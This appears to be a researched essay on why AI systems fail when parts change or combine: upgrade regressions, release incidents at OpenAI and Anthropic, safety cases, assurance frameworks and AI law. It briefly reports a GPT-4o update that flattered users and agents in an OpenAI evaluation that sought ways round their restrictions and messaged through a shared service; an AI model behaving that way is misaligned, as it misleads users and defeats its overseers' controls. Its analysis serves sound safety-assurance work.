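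Replacing the model in an agent that uses tools can make the agent perform worse, even when the new model leads in public tests. In July 2026, Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reported on 711 office workflows with fixed tools and policies, each run five times. GPT-5.5 left the database in exactly the right state 65.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 62.0%, although Sol had beaten it on seven of eight public agent tests. In the workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and Sol reliably failed, two thirds of the failures involved a wrong value or an unnecessary action, such as a duplicate ticket. Toloka sells evaluations, and it ran the two models months apart, so a change in OpenAI's service could explain some of the difference. All eleven other upgrades it tested within a model family raised the average score.

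Sheng and Lu found much higher rates in small open models, but these rates need careful interpretation. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test rose by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 got 29.3% of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong. Qwen2.5 had answered only about 42% of the questions correctly, so some of its right answers were probably lucky guesses. On school maths, where Qwen2.5 was usually right, only 2.6% of its correct answers became wrong after the same upgrade.

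### Making a new version compatible

A developer can train a new model to avoid negative flips, which are errors on examples the old model got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* makes an image classifier imitate its predecessor, with extra weight on the examples the predecessor got right, so that it is less likely to copy the predecessor's mistakes. *MUSCLE* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models by training an adapter for compatibility. This reduced negative flips while mostly keeping the performance gains, and it helped most when the two versions were about equally good.

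Customers who rent a model usually can't retrain it this way, but they can change the prompt. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) collects the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and uses them to revise the prompt for the new model.

Another option is to keep both models and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three upgrades. In one, it repaired five of 17 negative flips on a coding test and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three tasks. The other two had no net gain, because the old model also failed requests that the new one would have got right. They chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a real deployment might do worse.

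### Four failures after release

The GPT-4o update that flattered users had passed OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday OpenAI could clearly see the problem from its monitoring of early use.

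The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on a reward based on the same kind of ratings. It remains unclear whether this was a coherence failure, since nobody had tested the separate changes for flattery.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude. The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests between servers raised that share to 16% at its peak. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The second fault was a configuration error that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

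The third fault's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Two steps in the calculation used different numerical precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable. Each step worked as designed, so this earlier problem was close to a pure coherence failure. The engineers added a workaround.

In August 2025 engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a defect that sometimes made a fast method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results. Engineers could reproduce the defect with a small program that ran only that operation, so it was an inherited fault.

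Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and an initial release to a small group. They missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints led the company to investigate, although at first it couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

The fault at the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 was simpler. ChatGPT used a router to choose between versions of the model, including a slower one for harder questions. Users complained that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day". This sounds like an ordinary outage of one component, but Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting how the router made its choices, so some of them may have been poor even while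 it was working. He didn't say in the post which tests the router had passed or whether OpenAI noticed the outage before its users did.

Anthropic had another set of overlapping faults in spring 2026. Two came from the lower reasoning default and the instruction to write less. The third came from a change on 26 March that was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026) reports that a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. This too was an ordinary bug, but a test would have found it only by leaving a session idle for over an hour and then continuing it for several turns. Anthropic says that neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. The three changes affected different users at different times, which made them look like one general decline.

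### Releasing a change safely

Before changing anything, a team needs a record of what is running. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the model, its settings, the harness and tool versions, the data and the tests. It also advises deciding in advance which behaviour the change must preserve, transform, add or retire. Otherwise a team may mistake an intended change for a regression, or overlook a check that has disappeared.

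The team can then replay saved cases several times on both the old and new systems. It has to rerun the old system because those results vary too. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, a median of 13% of hard coding tasks switched between pass and fail when researchers reran the same system, the same figure as when they swapped the harness. Tests that didn't run must not count as passes. In one of Liu and colleagues' own trials, usage limits disrupted 132 of 171 attempts. If several parts change at once, the team also needs the joint tests described in the previous section.

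When cases fail, engineers can adjust the prompts and replay all the saved cases. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio did this, and reports that a fixed procedure shortened the work from a couple of months to a couple of weeks. Repeated adjustment can overfit the prompts to the saved cases, so *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises adding new cases regularly.

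The team also needs a rule for rejecting changes. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which software proposed changes to the harness around a fixed model. Always installing the best-scoring proposal lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 56.1%. With a rule that weighed gains against new failures, accuracy was 66.5%. A team may prefer to reject any change that reliably worsens safety behaviour, even if it improves other results.

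The next step is to release the change to a few users, but a test on a small group can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose 10% of answers are normally bad, and a routing error makes half of the misrouted answers bad. If the error affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate rises only to 10.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 140,000 requests in each group. If the error affects 16% of requests, about 435 in each group are enough. Separate figures for each server type, or a direct check that requests reach the right server, would reveal the rare error much sooner.

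Finally, the team needs to be able to restore the old version. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on the Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly, then took about another day to return fully to the old model. A customer can't go back once the provider has shut the old model down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) estimated that 82% of open-source applications' moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Human reviewers classed only 40% of these late moves as repairs to live systems, so not all of the applications had broken. But in 8% of all the moves the reviewers confirmed, the application had failed silently, including one for identifying dog breeds that had answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

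Rolling back a change can itself create a mismatch. If a team has rebuilt its search index with a new embedding model, restoring only the old question encoder would recreate the search failure that lasted nine days in Paul and Nandy's example. The team has to save and restore matching versions together, including any memory the new version has written. It also has to limit what an agent can do during the trial, because restoring the old software doesn't reverse a payment or recall an email.

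## Building and judging a safety case from evidence about the parts

A team that has tested its system and planned how to update it may still have to convince a regulator, a customer or its own managers that the system is safe enough to use. It can do this with a safety case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence such as test results, an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, and a description of the context in which the claim should hold.

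*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire, and that offshore oil and the railways followed after major accidents in the 1980s. A regulator sets goals and the company has to show how it meets them, which suits industries that change faster than detailed rules can. Habli and colleagues support the method but acknowledge critics' complaint that little robust evidence shows it is effective. A safety case can also become mere paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

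### The step from parts to whole

Consider an invented company with a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A language model writes each answer, and a filter from another supplier blocks answers that it classifies as harmful. The company's safety case has these elements:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Harmful answers reach users at most 5 times in 100,000 |
| Context | Members of the public ask about common medicines, and the chatbot uses this model and this filter |
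| Evidence about the model | It writes a harmful answer once in 1,000 |
| Evidence about the filter | It misses 5% of the harmful texts in its supplier's test set |
| Argument | A harmful answer reaches a user only if the model writes it and the filter misses it, so the rate is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 |

The multiplication gives the right result only if the filter misses 5% of the harmful answers that this model writes. The supplier measured that rate on openly dangerous texts, such as instructions for poisoning someone, which the model already refuses to write. The model's own harmful answers are mostly polite, confident advice with the wrong dose for a child. If the filter misses 40% of those, then 40 of the 100 harmful answers in every 100,000 reach users, eight times as many as the company claims.

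Both test results are accurate, and repeating either test with more examples wouldn't reveal the problem. The company needs

P(model errs) × P(filter misses | model errs),

where the bar means "given that". It has used the filter's miss rate on other texts instead. The two rates can also differ because models' errors are often correlated. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, warn that two supposedly different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. They see the same danger when developers adapt one general-purpose model both to do a job and to guard it.

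Without further evidence, the company can claim only that harmful answers reach users at most 100 times in 100,000, because the filter might miss everything the model gets wrong. To justify the figure of 5, it would need:

- the filter's miss rate on harmful answers that this model has written
- the model's error rate on requests like those of real users, with the prompt and tools it will have in use
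- evidence that every answer passes through the filter, including answers in other languages
- tests of the complete chatbot, including users who rephrase a question after the filter has blocked an answer
- a record showing that the tested versions are the ones in use, and a rule for repeating the tests when either part changes

A small test of the filter on the model's own harmful answers would have exposed the error. With 20 such answers, a filter that misses 5% has less than a 2% chance of missing four or more, while one that misses 40% has a 98% chance. But the company would need about 20,000 answers to collect 20 harmful ones, and would have to find them without the filter. If it uses another model to find them, that model may miss the same answers as the filter, and the measured miss rate will be too low.

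Writing out the argument helps an assessor spot such a gap. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published outline of a safety case in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. If the medicines company also left out its argument, the reader would see two good test results and a reassuring total, but not the assumption that connects them.

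### Why aviation regulators look at the whole aircraft

Rushby (2011) writes in *Composing Safe Systems* that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes and engines but not their components. Rushby explains this by distinguishing properties that must hold most of the time from those that must always hold. Engineers can usually predict a system's ordinary behaviour from its parts, but when a property that should always hold fails, investigators generally find that some parts interacted unexpectedly. Regulators therefore want to see the parts together in a specific aircraft.

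Aviation allows some parts, such as engines, to be approved separately, but approving an engine doesn't settle whether the aircraft is safe. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an engine that breaks apart and cuts the aircraft's power, hydraulic and fuel lines. The damage depends partly on where the aircraft's designers put those lines.

Aircraft designers also limit how parts can affect each other. In older aircraft, the autopilot and the flight management system had separate computers. Modern aircraft run many critical programs on shared computers and networks, so their designers use partitioning, which protects each program as if it had its own machine. A faulty program can't write into another's memory or flood the network with messages. When engineers add a new program, partitioning preserves the properties they have already established. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation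 lacked this protection, because they could exchange messages through a shared package service.

Partitioning removes unintended connections but doesn't show that the intended ones work. Rushby describes a program meant to remove secrets from messages before they reach an unclassified network. Partitioning can ensure that no message bypasses this program, but someone still has to show that it removes the secrets. The medicines company likewise has to ensure that no message bypasses its filter and show that the filter works.

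### Contracts between parts

An assume-guarantee contract can make the missing step explicit. The filter's supplier might promise that the filter will block at least 95% of harmful texts, provided they resemble the texts in the supplier's test set. The medicines company would then know to compare its model's harmful answers with that test set.

In the standard form of this reasoning, engineers verify that part A guarantees property p if its surroundings provide q, and that part B guarantees q if its surroundings provide p. When they connect A and B, each part becomes the other's surroundings. Under certain technical conditions that keep the argument from being circular, the combined system guarantees both p and q.

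Rushby points out a practical difficulty. If different people design A and B for general use, it takes luck or unusual foresight for the assumptions and guarantees to match. One remedy is to work out the least that a part needs from its surroundings. Rushby demonstrates this with a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker passes on the result only if they agree. The pair obviously fails if both processors are faulty and give the same wrong answer. An automated search of an abstract design also found less obvious failures:

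- The wiring sends different wrong inputs to two healthy processors, and both inputs happen to give the same result.
- A faulty processor receives the right input and a healthy one receives a wrong input, and their results happen to agree.
- The wiring sends the same wrong input to both processors.

Designers can prevent the failure that occurs with two healthy processors by having each processor send the checker its input along with its result. The checker can then detect when the inputs differ. This doesn't help when both processors receive the same wrong input. Similarly, if two language models check each other's answers using the same outdated document, they may agree on a wrong answer.

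The search treated the calculation as an unknown function, so it didn't depend on what the processors compute. An assessor could use a similar search to find assumptions about the connections around a language model. But that search couldn't show whether the model satisfies those assumptions, and it would have to allow for models that give different answers to the same input.

Assumptions about a learned part are hard to state precisely. An engineer can specify an acceptable voltage for a motor, but there is no agreed measure of whether a harmful answer "resembles" a test set. A measurable condition also helps only if someone thinks to include it. Habli and colleagues describe a comparison of image classifiers in which accuracy fell at different rates as haze increased, so which model was best depended on the amount of haze. A contract based on clear images could lead an engineer to choose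 the wrong model for a hazy city.

A learned part's guarantee is also hard to check during use. Habli and colleagues note that a running system usually has no correct label to compare with an image classifier's output. The guarantee itself is often only an average over a test set, as a refusal rate is.

### Car parts designed for unknown uses

Carmakers' suppliers often have to design a part before they know which car it will go into. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 allows for this with a "safety element out of context", a part that the supplier analyses separately from any particular use. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice. In their example, which one of them had advised on, a flat electric motor might drive a single wheel or the whole rear axle, and a car might have one to four of them. The supplier had to consider all these arrangements, which was harder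 than analysing one known car.

The same fault can have different effects depending on how the parts are arranged. If a motor driving one wheel suddenly stops, the car may pull to one side, whereas the failure of a motor on the axle would affect both wheels. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor, and its developer can't list them all. A customer can still use the developer's test results, but has to check them against the product it is building.

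### Starting from the system

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers should concentrate on using AI safely instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. They say that a large model has a huge number of individually rare defects, that training can't remove them all, and that nobody knows exactly how the model works. They therefore recommend treating the model as an untrusted part and checking its behaviour from outside while it runs. They also recommend several layers of protection, so that no single failure can cause an accident.

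This works best when a simple program can recognise danger. In one of Habli and colleagues' examples, a monitor stops an AI component from sending unexpectedly large changes of direction to a drone's propellers. A conventional program can do this without knowing the best flight path. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking is much harder for general assistants, because it isn't easy to specify a correct answer. The checker will probably need AI too, and they want it to be different from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable.

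The medicines company has followed much of this advice by adding an external filter, but its safety case still fails because it hasn't tested the filter on the model's mistakes. The model's own behaviour also still matters when there is external protection, because an agent that looks for ways round its restrictions, as some did in OpenAI's evaluation, is harder to guard against than one that makes random errors.

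Habli and colleagues at the University of York propose a broader structure called the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. It places an ethical argument about benefits, harms and fairness above an argument about the whole system's safety, which is supported by separate arguments about specialised and general-purpose models. Different teams can develop parts of this modular safety case, but the system argument determines what each part has to show.

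For example, in a satellite system for detecting wildfires, the designers started from the danger that emergency services would miss a fire. They required the system to identify 95% of the active fires in its images, locate each within 200 metres and report it within three hours. False alarms could also send firefighters to the wrong place, so the designers limited them to 52 a month, the existing service's average.

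Starting from possible harm can also reveal problems that an overall score would not show. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommended doses of a drug for patients with sepsis. Sudden large changes in the dose can be dangerous. The model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers changed the model's inputs and added a training penalty for large changes, the figure fell to 8%.

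A team can use the BIG argument to explain how the parts interact, but the team still has to find the interactions. Habli and colleagues themselves call for case studies of real AI systems.

Feakins and colleagues, also at York, object to dividing a safety case into separate cases for stages or components, such as one for pretraining alone, arguing that this makes the whole system harder to evaluate. The objection applies less to the BIG argument's modules, because the system argument connects them. Feakins and colleagues also think that testing a finished model isn't enough. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced risks throughout development, not because test aircraft didn't crash.

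### Calculating safety from the parts' scores

The Composable Assurance Framework takes a more automated approach. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, proposes attaching machine-readable assertions to each part. An assertion records a property, a description, the method of measurement, the result, the evidence and the conditions of the test. A digital fingerprint links it to the exact version tested. Software then combines the assertions according to fixed rules:

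- Propagation calculates a new value when a part changes.
- Aggregation combines the values of several parts.
- Dependency makes one assertion valid only if others are.

Before each release, the software compares the results with a safety policy and can block the release. If one part changes, the software rechecks only the assertions that depend on that part.

Zhao illustrates the framework with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The original 8,000 documents have a factual accuracy of 0.95. The developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80, and the propagation rule calculates a weighted average:

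(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92.

This is a reasonable figure for the collection, but the accuracy of the chatbot's answers also depends on which documents it retrieves. If users mostly ask about the new subjects and 60% of the retrieved documents are new, the average accuracy of what the model reads is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.86. This average doesn't account for possible contradictions between old and new documents.

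As an example of aggregation, Zhao combines two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 in a voting system and gives it the lower score, 0.6. Zhao calls this rule conservative, but a voting system can do worse than its weakest member. Suppose three models face ten attacks and a majority decides:

| Model | Attacks that defeat it | Attacks it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 of 10 |
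| B | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 of 10 |
| Majority vote | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 of 10 |

Each of the first six attacks defeats two models and therefore the majority. The minimum rule would give the system a score of 0.6, but its actual score is 0.4. The rule has no term for how the models' failures overlap.

The dependency rule has a similar gap. Under Zhao's formula, the example chatbot counts as truthful only if its data are accurate and its search finds the right documents. The release check treats these necessary conditions as sufficient. Neither covers whether the language model's answer agrees with the documents it receives, so a chatbot that misreads good documents could still pass as truthful.

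Later in the example, a monitor samples 1,000 live answers and detects a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5%. The policy requires an alert above 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%. Zhao suggests that users had begun asking about subjects the documents didn't cover well. If so, the previous version would probably have the same problem. The monitor is still the most convincing part of the example, because it checks the assembled system's answers to real users.

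Zhao's framework could include more measurements of this kind. Before release, a team could require an assertion that it can establish only by running the assembled system. The version records would also help the medicines company by showing when a filter's test result belonged to an older version. But rechecking only the affected parts requires a complete list of dependencies. For Bob's bank account, the software would need a record that his group membership and the list of accounts jointly determine his access.

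### What component evidence is good for

Component tests are still useful. If 50 companies use the same filter, its supplier can test it thoroughly once and share the results. Each customer then only has to check whether the results apply to its own system, which is less work than testing the filter from scratch. The supplier may also have access to training data and internal measurements that its customers don't.

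Testing the components before assembly also reveals faults that the full system would inherit, such as a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. If a fault appears later, records of the components' earlier behaviour help the team find its source.

Whole-system tests can't replace this evidence, because they can't cover every combination, and measuring very rare failures takes an especially large number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that harmful answers reach users less than 5 times in 100,000, the medicines company would need about 60,000 randomly chosen answers, none of them harmful. With component tests, the company can concentrate on difficult cases, such as harmful texts that look harmless, and learn more about what to test in the complete chatbot.

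I think a good safety case uses evidence about the parts to narrow down what could go wrong and to decide where to look for interactions. It then needs evidence from the assembled system about each interaction that could change its conclusion.

### What the law assesses

Some laws require an assessment of the assembled system, while others mainly cover the model inside it. A company can therefore comply with one law without producing the evidence that another requires.

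| Rules | Main subject | Who has the main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The assembled system | The system's provider |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model | The model's provider |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | The most powerful models and their catastrophic risks | The model's developer |

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. Recital 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describes models as essential components that need others, such as a user interface, to become systems. The Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which checks whether they meet the legal requirements. Before the July 2026 amendments, Article 43 in the European Commission's edition required a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a learning system were exempt if the provider had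 planned and documented them at the first assessment. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the provider carried out the assessment itself.

Article 43 therefore applies to the whole system, which is the right level for finding coherence failures, but it doesn't specify which combinations of parts to test. A provider could still assess its system with a calculation like the medicines company's. The rules also don't apply yet to most of these systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

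The Act also helps system providers get information from their suppliers. Article 25, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires a high-risk system's provider and the suppliers of its models, tools and other components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. If a company changes another firm's system so that it becomes high-risk, the original firm must share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original firm can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

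Article 53 of the Act, also in the Commission's edition, requires providers of general-purpose models to explain the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build them into systems. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 25 also exempts suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models. A team that downloads a public adapter may therefore have no right to the maker's help, even though incorrect descriptions of adapters can ruin a merge.

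These duties can uncover inherited faults and mismatched assumptions, but a supplier can't disclose a failure that appears only in someone else's system. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of a financial adviser made from several agents, whose interaction may create behaviour, and therefore risks, that the individual models don't have. Schnurr concludes that assessing such a system typically takes a comprehensive analysis, but that the Act requires one only if someone provides or uses the system in a high-risk area. It may also be hard to get a written agreement from every supplier, because an agent can connect to a web service while running, and the service's owner may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system.

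The American state laws define their scope by the model. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people. A large developer must publish a safety framework for its frontier models. A company that builds a medicines chatbot on someone else's model normally doesn't count as a frontier developer.

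California's law can still cover risks from a frontier model combined with other software. A California State Assembly analysis lists an exclusion for harm that the model and other software cause together, but it applies only if the model didn't materially contribute. A developer may therefore have to consider systems that other companies build, but the law doesn't require it to test each one.

New York and Illinois take much the same approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, tied its definition of catastrophic risk to a developer developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. This definition can cover an assembled system when the model's developer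 runs it, for example as a group of agents inside the company.

Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). A clean audit will be useful evidence about how the developer manages its risks, but it won't show that the medicines company's filter catches the model's mistakes.

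### Questions for an assessor

McDermid and colleagues see merit in having a second team write a "risk case", which argues that the system is unsafe, so that a regulator can compare the two. Feakins and colleagues are more doubtful, and point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases. With or without a second team, an assessor can put these questions to anyone whose safety case rests on component tests:

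1. Where does the argument move from the parts to the whole, and what evidence supports that step? If nobody can point to the step, the case has simply assumed it.
2. Did each component's tests use the inputs that the other components will send it? Results from a supplier's own test set don't answer this.
3. Can component results establish this property at all? If a theorem says they can, the assessor should ask who checked its conditions in this system.
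4. What could make several protections fail together? They may share a base model, training data or an outdated document.
5. What connects the components besides the links in the design, such as shared logs or software services?
6. What did each supplier assume about how customers would use its component, and who compared that with the actual use? This includes free components whose makers have no contract with the company.
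7. Which combinations did the team run, how did it choose them, and how high a failure rate could its tests have missed?
8. Which changes would make the evidence out of date, and how would the team find out about them?
9. What is the worst result that the component evidence allows? For the medicines chatbot, it is 100 harmful answers in 100,000. If that rate is unacceptable, the assessor shouldn't approve the chatbot until the company has tested the filter on the model's own mistakes.
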